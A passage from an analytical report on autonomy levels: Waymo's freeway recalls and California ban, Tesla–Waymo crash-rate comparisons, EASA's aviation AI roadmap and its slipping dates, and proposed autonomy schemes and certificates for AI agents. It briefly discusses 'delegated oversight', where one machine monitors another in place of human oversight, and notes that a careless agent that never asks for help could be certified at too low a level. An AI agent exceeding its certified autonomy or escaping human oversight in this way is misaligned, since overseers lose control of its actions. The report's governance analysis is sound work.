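Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, where its most serious regulatory trouble in 2026 arose. In June it recalled almost 4,000 vehicles because their software could fail to recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). Cars in San Francisco and Phoenix had driven into closed areas.

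The problem recurred when three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, California, and another tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incident had involved no collision or injury.

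The ban was the second halt to Waymo's freeway rides in California that year, according to Potter (*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. It had been driving on them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Later that month, Waymo recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles twice on the same day, once for entering closed freeway lanes and once for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand, according to Rivers (2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

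Waymo's cars were Level 4 on city streets and remained Level 4 when they began driving on freeways, even though the change raised their speed and exposed them to new hazards. A record of 271 million miles on slower roads is weak evidence of how a car will respond to traffic cones at 65 mph.

California's permit system handled the distinction better than the driving level could. The department restricted only the part of the operating domain where it had found a hazard and left city service alone. In 2023, it had suspended Cruise's driverless operation altogether. A regulator can more easily impose a narrower restriction early because it does not have to shut down a whole business.

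Waymo was meanwhile expanding quickly, from ten cities in March to 15 in November by Paoletto's count. Aguilar Prieto counts 13 operating areas, which may reflect a different grouping. Waymo's approach to a new city includes closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads. These steps act as gates only if the company will delay an opening when the results are poor. The June recall and the November ban suggest that its checks on the freeway fix were not good enough.

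### Why the Tesla and Waymo figures cannot be ranked

Tesla promotes Full Self-Driving as having nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. That figure and Waymo's 82% measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show which company is safer.

| | Tesla's driver assistance | Waymo's driverless service |
|---|---|---|
| Who can catch an error | The driver | Nobody in the driver's seat |
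| Roads in the figures | Motorways and city streets | City streets only |
| Who chooses when to use it | The driver | The company |
| How crashes come to light | Data from the car, if Tesla receives it | Sensors and staff monitoring a fleet |
| Mileage | Tesla's own reports | Published by city, with data for researchers |

A driver's choice of when to use a system can considerably distort its safety record. A Tesla owner may switch Full Self-Driving off before a confusing junction and back on afterwards. The system's record then leaves out the hardest part of the trip and any crash there. A driverless Waymo has to handle the junction or take another route.

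A rate calculation makes the missing exposure plain. Waymo's cars were in 79 city-street crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed:

79 crashes ÷ 271.3 million miles = 0.29 crashes per million miles

Motorhead counts 414 airbag crashes involving Teslas with driver assistance in use off the highway between January and September 2026. The crash rate would be that count divided by the miles Teslas drove with the same assistance, on the same kinds of road, in those nine months. The mileages below are invented.

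| Tesla miles off the highway | Tesla crashes per million miles | Compared with Waymo's 0.29 |
|---|---|---|
| 700 million | 0.59 | About twice as high |
| 1.4 billion | 0.30 | About the same |
| 2.8 billion | 0.15 | About half |

The same 414 crashes could therefore make Tesla look much worse than Waymo or much better. According to Motorhead, Tesla reported driving 42% of its miles off the highway, so the middle row would require about 3.3 billion miles in total. The other differences would remain even if the exact mileage were known. If Tesla's figure were 0.15, that would be partly because drivers braked in time, so it would not show how the cars would perform without them.

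Motorhead's own headline claim, that Tesla's systems have become less safe than people, has the same problems. Crashes off the highway rose 186% in a year, but the share of miles driven off the highway also grew. City streets are harder to drive than highways, so a worse overall average could come from people using the software there more often, even if the software itself did not get worse.

Reporting rules have made comparisons harder still. Until a 2025 amendment, operators of driverless cars had to report very minor incidents, such as scraping the underside of a car when entering a car park. IIHS reviewed 736 public-road crashes that happened with the automation engaged and judged that only 22% were serious enough for a person to have reported them to the police. Operators also do not have to publish mileage. Waymo does so voluntarily, so IIHS could calculate Waymo's crash rate but not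 Cruise's or Zoox's.

The evidence does not show that crash risk rises with the driving level. Waymo's Level 4 service has a crash rate on city streets far below the human average, while regulators have documented a serious hazard in a Level 2 product. The evidence also does not show that risk falls as the level rises, since Cruise ran a Level 4 service too and Tesla's has no published crash rate. Waymo achieved its results with its own equipment, roads and procedures, so a new Level 4 service can't be assumed to match them.

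### Level 3, late and narrow

Level 3 sits between these two approaches. The driver may look away but must take over when asked. Audi planned to be the first to offer it, and in 2017 it presented an A8 saloon with a system for motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. It never activated the system for customers and dropped the plan in 2020. Audi had built the car before regulators had an international procedure for approving such a feature. A United Nations forum adopted one, with the same speed limit, a couple of months after Audi gave up. An agreed date might have helped by getting the rule and the car ready together, as happened in Japan with Honda.

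Mercedes-Benz got further with its Drive Pilot, which German regulators approved at the end of 2021 and which reached Nevada and California in 2023. Drivers could watch a film while it was on, and Mercedes accepted responsibility for crashes. According to 凤凰网's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), a Chinese news report, it worked only in congested motorway traffic, in clear daytime weather, on roads with a detailed map, and at no more than 64 km/h. (A later German version could reach 95 km/h.) Drive Pilot cost €5,000 to €9,000 in Germany and $2,500 a year in the United States.

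Few customers had much use for Drive Pilot, Mercedes's Level 3 system. Mercedes left it out of the new S-Class in January 2026 and removed it from the revised EQS. Both cars now rely on a Level 2 system that handles junctions, turns and traffic lights. The company's technology chief said that being first with a technology does not mean it meets customers' needs. Mercedes now intends to skip Level 3 and expects to mass-produce Level 4 cars after 2030. Auto24's *Mercedes-Benz раптово відмовився від просунутого автопілота у нових авто в США* also attributes the retreat to the technology's limitations in real conditions.

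The time a person needs to take over helps explain those limits. Under the United Nations rule, the driver has about ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself. In that time it travels 178 metres at 64 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h. The system has to handle whatever happens over that distance, so at high speed a Level 3 car needs much of the ability of a Level 4 car. The maker takes on most of the responsibility, but the driver still has to stay awake.

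China's first conditional approvals, in December 2025, were almost as narrow. One covered a Changan model in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h in congested traffic, and the other covered an Arcfox model in Beijing at up to 80 km/h, both on specified expressways. Designated operators were to run the first cars, so private buyers had to wait. IIHS still described vehicles with Level 3 systems as "very rare" in July 2026. They have driven too few miles for anyone to tell whether they are safer than Level 2 or Level 4 vehicles.

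The levels did not always arrive in numerical order. In the United States, Waymo opened its driverless service to the public three years before Mercedes introduced Level 3. In China, Baidu's Level 4 taxis came about three years before the first Level 3 approvals. Google went from a supervised trial straight to Level 4, Tesla went from Level 2 to a service meant to run without a driver, and Mercedes went from Level 3 back to Level 2. Japan legalised Level 3 and then Level 4, and they arrived in that order, with a Level 3 car in 2021 and a Level 4 service in 2023.

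In two of the three countries, a regulator that treated Level 3 as preparation for Level 4 would have written rules for private cars that hand control back to their owners, while companies were deploying taxis with no driver to take over.

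## The European aviation regulator's AI roadmap and its moving dates

The European aviation regulator, EASA, expects airliner manufacturers to take its levels of autonomy in order, whereas carmakers reached the driving levels out of order. Systems would first assist the crew, then share its work, and finally operate without a crew. EASA published dates for these stages in February 2020 and again in May 2023, and the dates for the later stages changed considerably between the two versions. It also set dates for its guidance on the evidence manufacturers will need, so its schedule for autonomy can be compared with its schedule for safeguards.

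### Six levels of authority

EASA sorts AI systems by what they do and by how much authority the person keeps. Authority here means the ability to decide and act without anyone else's approval. The table is based on the second issue of EASA's concept paper, non-binding guidance on machine learning published in March 2024.

| Level | EASA's name | What the system does | Authority of the person |
|---|---|---|---|
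| 1A | Human augmentation | Gathers or analyses information | Full |
| 1B | Human assistance | Helps the person choose between options | Full |
| 2A | Human-AI cooperation | Acts, and may decide, under the person's direction | Full |
| 2B | Human-AI collaboration | Decides and acts under the person's supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Safeguarded advanced automation | Decides and acts; the person can step in after an alert | Limited |
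| 3B | Non-supervised advanced automation | Decides and acts with nobody involved | None |

A system that suggests a radio frequency for the pilot to accept or correct is at Level 1B. One that lands the aircraft automatically while the pilot watches, ready to abort, is at Level 2A. EASA's example of Level 2B is a virtual co-pilot that talks with the human pilot, shares goals and swaps tasks as the flight develops. At Level 3A, one person might oversee a fleet of drones and end a single drone's flight when an alert sounds.

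Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed grading each of four functions separately. The scheme borrows these functions but gives each system a single label, the highest level that any of its functions reaches. A manufacturer in doubt should choose the higher level. The label stays fixed, so an aircraft system at 2B is still at 2B when the pilot has taken back all the tasks. An SAE level, by contrast, applies to a driving feature only while the feature is in use.

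The boundaries between levels are less clear than the table suggests. In one passage of the concept paper, the person carries out every action at Level 1, but another passage allows a Level 1 system to act automatically in some operations. The levels have also changed over time. In the 2020 roadmap, 2A meant that a person performed a function while the machine monitored, and 2B meant the reverse. By September 2026, EASA (2026) also listed a Level 0 for systems that process information in the background without direct contact with a user. The dates for "Level 2" in different editions therefore refer to somewhat different things.

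### Criticality counts separately

EASA avoids one weakness of the driving levels by giving every system both an AI level, based on who has authority, and a separate assurance level, based on how bad a failure would be. For airborne equipment, the assurance level runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to D, where its effects would be minor. Both levels determine how many of the concept paper's objectives a manufacturer must meet, and the assurance level also determines whether someone independent must check the work.

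The paper calls the AI level "rather independent" of criticality. A display that only helps a pilot find the runway is at Level 1A, but if it shows the runway in the wrong place in fog, it could cause a crash. A scheme that graded only authority would give that display the lightest treatment. In the harm-rate product used earlier for office agents and cars, EASA's AI level mostly corresponds to the chance that somebody catches a failure, and its assurance level accounts for severity.

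Under the concept paper, EASA will also initially refuse airborne machine-learning components at assurance levels A and B. For models trained by unsupervised learning, which look for patterns in unlabelled data, it will accept only level D. The agency explains that the industry has little experience with its guidance and that nobody has yet settled how to meet some of the hardest objectives, such as quantifying how much worse a model might perform on data it wasn't trained on. EASA will reconsider these limits when it has more experience, but gives no date.

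This ceiling applies to the most ambitious entries on the agency's timeline. Software that replaced an airliner's co-pilot would probably need to perform functions whose failure could be catastrophic. If so, the forecast for single-pilot airliners depends on EASA lifting the restriction, and EASA has no schedule for doing so. The timeline does not show this dependence.

Safety-related systems also may not keep learning while in service, as EASA confirmed to the training publisher Halldale in *Navigating the Runway*. Manufacturers must train a model beforehand, freeze it for approval and introduce any update through a documented change. This partly protects the agency against a capability jump that leaves the level unchanged, because a stronger model in the same role would still be a change that somebody has to assess.

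### How far the dates moved

After feedback from the industry, EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) replaced the manufacturers' forecasts that EASA (2020) had used.

| Stage | Date given in February 2020 | Date given in May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First approvals of AI that assists people | 2025 | 2025 | None |
| Single-pilot airliners | 2030 | 2035 | 5 years later |
| Autonomous airliners | 2035 | 2050 or later | At least 15 years later |

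The second edition came out 39 months after the first and set the date for single-pilot airliners five years later and the date for autonomous airliners at least fifteen years later. Both stages were therefore further away in 2023 than in 2020. Single-pilot airliners went from ten years away to twelve, and autonomous airliners went from fifteen years away to at least twenty-seven.

EASA always presented these dates as forecasts. It described 2035 as "not a formal target but rather a prediction" based on what the main companies expected, and it anticipated from the start that the first timeline would need adjusting. Revising the forecast was reasonable, but the agency did not explain what information led it to do so. For the final stage it refers only to the current state of AI technology, so an outsider cannot tell whether the problem was the software, the evidence needed for approval or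 the manufacturers' original optimism.

Part of the fifteen-year slip may also have arisen because EASA changed its definition of autonomy. In 2020 the agency defined it as the ability to perform tasks in complex environments without human input. An airliner that flew from Paris to Tokyo with nobody at the controls would have qualified. In 2023 EASA reserved the word for a system "capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention, control or oversight, such as an aircraft that could decide to change its destination. The pilotless flight to Tokyo would now count as "advanced automation", which means working without human intervention under specified conditions.

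The 2023 text places advanced automation, including Level 3B, between 2035 and 2050, and puts only the "ultimate step towards autonomy" after 2050. If the autonomous airliner in the 2020 chart corresponds to a Level 3B airliner, the delay for the same capability could be anywhere from zero to fifteen years. The headline delay is still a fair reading of the two charts, since both use the word "autonomous" for their last entry, but it doesn't reliably show how much slower the technology turned out to be.

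The 2035 entry has a similar problem because it covers the first approvals of both Level 2 and Level 3A, which differ greatly in how much authority the person keeps. Its examples are single-pilot airliners and automated resolution of conflicts between aircraft. Approval of a modest Level 2A tool for air traffic controllers in 2035 could make the entry look correct even if every airliner still had two pilots. China's combined sales figure for Level 2 and Level 3 cars came true in a similar way, almost entirely through Level 2.

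At least one reader has already treated the forecast as firmer than it is. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the Spanish flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035. He suggested that flight schools might concentrate on Level 1 systems in the short term. But the roadmap describes Level 2 as building up gradually from 2025, and guidance for it is already available. If many schools and suppliers reason the same way as Mitchell, a cautious forecast for airliners could delay simple teaming tools that do not involve removing a pilot.

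The 2025 date has now passed, and it is hard to tell whether it was met. Some manufacturers were already applying EASA's first two concept papers to certification projects in 2023, under special conditions written for individual cases. In a September 2026 paper, though, EASA told Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that AI was "already being explored" for assisting aircrew and controllers, and listed guidance, research and a proposed rule as its deliverables. The paper mentioned no approval, but it was about the regulator's approach, so EASA might have had no reason to mention one. Still, an agency that gives a date for first approvals should announce the first one, because otherwise outsiders can't check whether the date was met.

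### Dates for the safeguards

The agency's dates for its own guidance are much easier to check.

| Document | Plan in 2020 | Plan in 2023 | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First guidance for Level 1 | 2021 | Already published | Published in December 2021 |
| First guidance for Level 2 | 2022 | 2023 | Draft in February 2023; published on 6 March 2024 |
| First guidance for Level 3 | 2024 | 2025, as a draft | Draft published on 3 June 2026 |
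| Final guidance for Levels 1 and 2 | 2026 | 2026 | Rulemaking under way |
| Final guidance for Level 3 | 2028 | 2028 | Not yet due |

EASA issued the Level 1 guidance on time. The Level 2 guidance came 14 months after the end of the year first planned for it, and the Level 3 draft came 17 months after the end of its planned year. The Level 3 delay is at least 17 months, because EASA promised usable guidance in its 2020 plan and has so far issued only a draft. EASA (2026) took comments on the draft until 12 August 2026.

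EASA credits the industry's early forecast with "triggering an aggressive initial EASA AI Roadmap timeline", which led the agency to write guidance in time for the first applications. In the next edition, EASA judged the forecast wrong about single-pilot airliners, but it was still useful because it prompted the agency to act. EASA's account is one of the clearest statements by any regulator that a date made it prepare, though the agency is praising its own plan. EASA also had other reasons to act, since it had already received applications to use machine learning and the EU was drafting its AI Act.

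The next stage is driven by that Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI across the economy. Its Article 108 requires aviation rules to take account of those requirements. On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics. It prepares the industry for requirements at Levels 1 and 2, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025).

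These specifications are generic, so a second proposal has to connect them to the existing rules for areas such as aircraft, crews and air traffic control. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that this proposal was due in 2026, but EASA did not include it among the recent work it listed that September. EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, name 17 sets of rules that the agency intends to amend, from pilot licensing to ground handling.

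The same terms base the work on the 2024 concept paper, which stops at Level 2. Rules for Level 3 will therefore need either a broader task or a new one, and the deadline for the final Level 3 guidance has not moved. In 2020 EASA planned four years between the first Level 3 guidance and the final version. Because the draft is late, it now has about two and a half years at most. That may be enough, since the Level 2 guidance took only 13 months to go from draft to publication. But the shorter schedule puts pressure on EASA, and rushing the guidance on systems with no human supervision would be worse than publishing it late.

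In 2023 EASA thought that autonomous products might require a change to Article 14 of the AI Act, which demands effective human oversight of high-risk systems. A blog post on the new draft, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes "delegated oversight", which looks like a way around this. An independent system would do the monitoring that a person would otherwise do. Aircraft have used separate monitors for decades, and they can catch errors. But whether one machine checking another counts as human oversight is as much a legal question as a technical one, and the answer could decide whether Level 3B can be used lawfully in Europe before the Act is amended.

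### Did dating the safeguards work better?

The guidance dates were delayed by months, while the autonomy dates moved by years. But the guidance dates were also much closer, and plans for the next year are usually more accurate than plans for the next decade, so it is fairer to compare each delay with the time originally allowed. The calculation below counts that time from February 2020 to the end of the planned year.

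| Item | Time allowed in 2020 | Time taken, or expected in 2023 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 guidance | 23 months | 22 months | None |
| Level 2 guidance | 35 months | 49 months | 40% |
| Level 3 draft guidance | 59 months | 76 months | 29% |
| Single-pilot airliners | 131 months | 191 months | 46% |
| Autonomous airliners | 191 months | At least 371 months | At least 94% |

By this measure, EASA predicted its own Level 2 work only slightly better than the industry predicted single-pilot airliners. The figures in the last two rows are still forecasts and could grow again. The advantage of dating safeguards therefore comes less from accurate dates than from what happens when a date is wrong.

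A late guidance document mostly delays approvals. That can be costly for a company with a finished product, but it doesn't put unsafe aircraft into service. Missing a date for autonomy does no harm either, unless a company or an agency tries to meet the date before the technology is ready. EASA can fairly be blamed for late guidance, because it controls when it publishes, but not for delays that occur because engineers haven't found a way to verify a neural network.

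Despite the delays, the Level 2 guidance came out well before single-pilot airliners are expected. The 2020 plan put the guidance eight years ahead of the airliners. The guidance came two years late, but the forecast for the airliners moved back five years, so the gap grew to eleven. In Japan, by contrast, work on a system for investigating self-driving crashes was still unfinished after the target date for 50 driverless services had passed.

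A deadline for a safeguard can push an agency to publish a weak one just to be on time. EASA handled this sensibly in 2024. It did not yet know how manufacturers could prove that a model was safe enough for the most critical uses, so it issued guidance that excluded them. This let companies with products for less critical uses go ahead, without EASA having to claim that it had solved the harder problems.

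### The dispute over smaller crews

The 2035 forecast depends on two steps towards a smaller crew. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other rests, and both are at the controls for take-off and landing. In single-pilot operations, one pilot flies the whole way. The first step matters commercially because long flights now carry a third or fourth pilot to provide rest breaks.

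Airbus had worked with Cathay Pacific towards extended minimum-crew flights on the A350, which they hoped to begin in about 2025. Dassault was interested in the idea for its business jets. Manufacturers argue that better automation could let one pilot manage a quiet cruise safely, with a colleague a few metres away. Pilots' unions, including the European Cockpit Association and the American union ALPA, have campaigned against any reduction in crew, arguing that the second pilot catches errors, shares the work when several things go wrong at once and takes over if the first falls ill. Both sides have a financial interest, since fewer pilots would mean lower costs for airlines and fewer jobs for union members, which is a good reason to want independent evidence.

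EASA commissioned a study led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) and published the results in 2025. The researchers asked whether a flight with one pilot resting could be shown to be as safe as today's two-pilot flight. They looked at the hazards that appear when a pilot is alone. The pilot might become incapacitated or fall asleep without anyone noticing, and a colleague woken in an emergency may be groggy for several minutes. Nobody cross-checks entries in the flight computer, and a visit to the toilet becomes a safety problem.

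The study concluded that, with current cockpits, there was not enough evidence to show a level of safety equal to that of two pilots. It did not find that such flights are unsafe, and it leaves open what a redesigned cockpit might achieve. The conclusion places the burden of proof on those who want the change, as aviation regulators normally do with new equipment.

EASA then dropped the planned rulemaking on extended minimum-crew flights from its European Plan for Aviation Safety. It planned instead to evaluate "smart cockpit" technology, which could make two-pilot flights safer before anyone considers removing a pilot. Unlike Uber, EASA changed its plan without an accident forcing it to. Manufacturers had hoped for a particular year, but the evidence the agency had asked for fell short.

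EASA has been slower to update its chart. In 2020 it promised to amend the roadmap every year, but the second edition took more than three years, and in September 2026 the agency still presented that edition as its current plan. The 2035 date for single-pilot airliners therefore predates the study. That date now looks optimistic, since regulators could not accept the easier step in 2025. The forecast would be more useful if EASA revised it or explained why it still stands.

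Unions also have an objection that changing the dates would not resolve. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that human operators "must remain the sole decision-making authority". It warned against rules that could be read as giving AI systems operational authority, "even limited", in safety-critical work. EASA defines the person's authority at Level 2B as only partial, so the objection applies to systems well short of a pilotless airliner. EASA answers that at Level 2 the person can intervene in every action and remains accountable for the flight. Google's commuters and Uber's operator could also have intervened at any time, so the main question is whether a pilot supervising a virtual co-pilot can realistically use that power.

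### An American roadmap without a ladder

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, sets out principles for approving AI, such as building on existing aviation safety requirements and starting with lower-risk uses to gain experience. It has no numbered levels of autonomy and gives no years in which aircraft should reach them.

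The FAA's roadmap mainly distinguishes between "learned" AI, which engineers train and then freeze, and "learning" AI, which continues to change in service. EASA makes the same distinction when it bars learning in flight, but gives more prominence to human authority. The FAA's starting point is arguably more useful to an inspector, because a single round of testing can cover a frozen model but not one that keeps changing. The FAA also warns against describing AI as a person. It wants responsibility to stay with the people who design and operate the system, and would presumably dislike terms such as "human-AI teaming".

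A roadmap without dates for autonomy cannot fall behind schedule or create pressure to declare a level early, but it also gives outsiders less to check. Readers can calculate that EASA's Level 3 draft was 17 months late and ask why. They can't do the same for an agency that promises to proceed step by step. A regulator could combine the two approaches by setting dates for its own guidance but not for aircraft autonomy.

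### An emergency landing that came early

Autoland, which the American aircraft electronics maker Garmin has sold since 2020, is a possible exception to the order of EASA's levels. It is for small aircraft that often have a single pilot. If the pilot collapses, a passenger can turn it on with a button, and in some circumstances it turns on automatically. It chooses an airport based on weather, terrain and fuel, broadcasts its plans by radio, flies the approach, lands, brakes and stops the engine. The FAA first approved it in 2020, in the Piper M600, a six-seat turboprop. EASA's roadmap that year gave 2035 as the date for autonomous airliners.

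Autoland has no EASA level, because the scheme covers AI and Autoland is conventional software that follows rules written by engineers. Its role still resembles Level 2A when a conscious pilot can switch it off, and Level 3B when the pilot is unconscious and nobody aboard can supervise it. EASA classifies a system by its highest capability, so a machine-learning version would probably be Level 3B. The 2023 roadmap gives "to support safety upon loss of human oversight" as an example of what that level is for.

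A function much like the last level therefore reached customers five years before EASA expected the first approvals at Level 1. This happened because Autoland only has to be safer than a flight whose pilot can no longer fly. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten pilots a year collapse alone at the controls, that all ten flights would otherwise crash, and that the system fails once in 20 attempts. It would reduce ten crashes a year to one every two years. The same failure rate over 10,000 ordinary flights would cause 500 crashes. Full authority in a rare emergency can be much easier to justify than partial authority on every flight, so a roadmap that ranks systems by authority will put them in the wrong order for approval.

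Garmin's automatic landing system was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when it landed a Beechcraft King Air at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. According to the operator, the aircraft had lost cabin pressure with two pilots and no passengers aboard. The system engaged automatically, and the pilots, who were conscious and wearing oxygen masks, chose to leave it on and monitor it. The landing showed that the whole sequence can work outside tests. Because the pilots could have taken over, it is weaker evidence of how the system would perform in the emergency it was designed for, when nobody aboard can fly the aircraft.

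EASA's rules have struggled to credit this kind of benefit, because certification has traditionally examined what happens when equipment fails and not how many lives it saves when it works. The 2024 concept paper allowed no reduction in the assurance level of AI components. According to mefby, the 2026 draft would permit a one-level reduction for a system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall, but not where failure could be most catastrophic. A dedicated EASA board would judge each case. This seems reasonable for an emergency system that acts only when a crash is otherwise likely. It would be riskier for a virtual co-pilot, whose maker could also claim a net benefit, because the estimate would depend on how often tired pilots make mistakes and how many of those mistakes the software would prevent.

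## Proposed autonomy levels for AI agents

An AI agent acts through tools, which let it run code, send messages or hand work to other agents. A chatbot without tools can only answer, so a person has to carry out whatever it suggests.

Developers agree on little else. OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", according to *Defining AI Agents*, while Anthropic emphasises that the model directs its own work and use of tools. Read strictly, OpenAI's wording excludes a program that asks permission before every step, yet most of the level schemes below include such programs.

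Researchers and companies have proposed these schemes since 2023. None has the standing that J3016 has in driving, and they measure different things, so a "Level 3 agent" in one may have little in common with a "Level 3 agent" in another.

### Levels based on the user's role

Feng and colleagues sort agents by what is left for the user to do.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
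|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request, or suggests an action and waits | Plan and direct all the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edit the agent's work or take it over |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and works alone for long periods, asking for advice | Give feedback and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or needs consent | Approve, refuse or supply a password |
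| 5 | Observer | Does everything alone | Read the logs and press an emergency off switch |

They argue that developers can choose among these levels without changing the model, the tools or the environment. As an example, they imagine asking the same agent at each level to explain how generative AI has affected the American economy. At Level 1 it suggests search terms and completes lines of code while the user plans the research. At Level 5 it finds the data, analyses it and delivers a finished report with charts.

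The argument works best for capable agents, because a developer can always make one stop and ask. It is weaker for less capable agents, because a developer can let one run unsupervised but can't make it finish a difficult job. Capability therefore still limits how much autonomy is useful.

Feng and colleagues also count other AI systems as users, so a Level 1 agent may take all its orders from another agent, and no person need be involved in its work. To find out whether a person is watching, one has to trace the requests back to their source.

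### Autonomy certificates

Under SAE's rules, a manufacturer decides the level of its own driving feature. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, which could be a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, certify the highest level at which an agent can operate.

A developer would give this body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a written argument with evidence that the agent stays at or below a particular level. The body would then run its own private tests. If the results supported the case, it would issue a certificate for that agent with a specific model, prompts, tools and environment. Otherwise the developer would have to revise the agent or the case and apply again.

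Other developers, and other agents, could read the certificate in the agent's metadata. Safety testers could use it to decide what to focus on. They might concentrate on long-term planning in an agent certified for Level 4 or 5, and on whether the agent asks for help at the right moments at Level 2 or 3. Someone building a team of agents could use it to avoid choosing only Level 1 agents, which would all wait for instructions, or only Level 5 agents, which would be hard to steer and audit.

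A new model, tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to repeat the same procedure to renew it, though a minor update might get a quicker review. This renewal requirement is the proposal's best feature and probably its greatest practical difficulty. A company that adds a tool every week would need 52 renewals a year, and a certifying body handling thousands of such companies would be tempted to approve them without careful review. Certifying an agent for a list of permitted tools in advance would reduce the work.

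A certificate would also establish only that an agent doesn't exceed its level, not that it is safe at that level. Even whether an agent exceeds its level is hard to test. Feng and colleagues suggest an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone and counts as Level 5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. If it falls short, testers add help, starting with simple approvals, until it passes, and the help it needed determines its level.

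This procedure could assign too low a level to a worrying kind of agent, a careless one that often fails and never asks for help. Such an agent would need a lot of assistance to pass the test, but in use it acts without anyone's involvement. The misclassification arises because the test measures how much help an agent needs, while the definition of autonomy concerns how much involvement the agent is designed to require.

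### Levels tied to capability

An older scheme from Google DeepMind, set out in *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), links autonomy to capability. It grades AI systems against skilled adults. A "competent" general system performs at least as well as the median adult on most mental tasks, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and an "exceptional" one the 99th. The scheme also defines six levels of autonomy, rising from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to a fully autonomous agent.

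Greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy, but people may still choose a lower one. A driving instructor, for instance, may want a car with no automation even when cars can drive themselves anywhere. Morris and colleagues thus also treat autonomy as a choice, but one with a ceiling that rises as models improve. (Their consultant, at Level 2, is the AI. Feng's consultant, at Level 3, is the user.)

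*Levels of AGI* (2023) listed autonomous personal assistants as "not yet unlocked" and rated fully autonomous agents as likely only with exceptional general systems. But a system can be good enough for one errand long before it matches experts at most things, and people handed over parts of an assistant's job without waiting for a model to pass such a broad threshold. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found customers' agents sending meeting reminders and watching inboxes for urgent messages with little human direction.

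### Permission as a separate grade

Zheng and colleagues grade capability and permission separately in their scheme for ExxonMobil, and they describe two systems that the company uses below their full capability. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could pursue a goal without supervision, but a badly chosen repair could corrupt other data, so a person approves consequential actions. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could act under supervision but only gives advice, partly because installing wrongly sized equipment deep in a well is hard to undo.

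Each system's autonomy is one level below what its capability would allow. Zheng and colleagues leave a wider evaluation to future work, so it isn't yet known whether reviewers in different departments would reach the same decisions or how much harm the restrictions prevent.

The scheme is also too strict with simple software. A system at the lowest capability grade may act only when a person invokes it, so the unsupervised calculator agent that Feng and colleagues describe would need someone to start every calculation.

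Permission can depend on the user as well as the task. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. A capability grade for the underlying model would be the same for both versions.

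### Autonomy as one dimension of four

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade an agent on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy is how much the agent can change its surroundings, goal complexity is how far it can break a goal into parts and balance them, and generality is the range of tasks it can do.

They score a Waymo car at 4 for autonomy, 4 for efficacy, 4 for goal complexity and 2 for generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, a model from 2024, gets 3, 3, 4 and 3 in the same order. A single level would hide that the car acts more independently and can do more physical damage, while the language model can do many more kinds of work.

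Efficacy comes closest to measuring risk. The score combines the size of an agent's effects with the kind of environment it acts in.

| Effect on the environment | Simulated | Mediated by people | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minor | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call efficacy a loose proxy for an agent's causal power and suggest that accounting for speed, scale and reversibility could improve it. The columns also don't cover agents that transfer money or change a live website by themselves, which include many of the agents that most worry companies. Such agents don't act only through people, as "mediated" agents do, or move tangible objects, as "physical" agents do, and they aren't in a simulation.

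### Progress by demonstrated reliability

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes four stages of autonomy. Assisted agents give recommendations, and collaborative agents plan and work alongside people. In supervised autonomy, agents carry out limited tasks under human review, and in governed autonomy they act more freely within rules that a company can audit. The pillars are transparency, accountability and trustworthiness, which in practice mean detailed logs, a record of who decided what, and rules for when a person must step in.

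They argue that an agent should move up because it has proved reliable, not because of "assumptions of readiness". An agent must therefore pass a gate to reach each stage, a requirement the other schemes mostly lack. But they do not specify how much reliability is enough, and their example of a customer service email agent illustrates the proposal without testing it.

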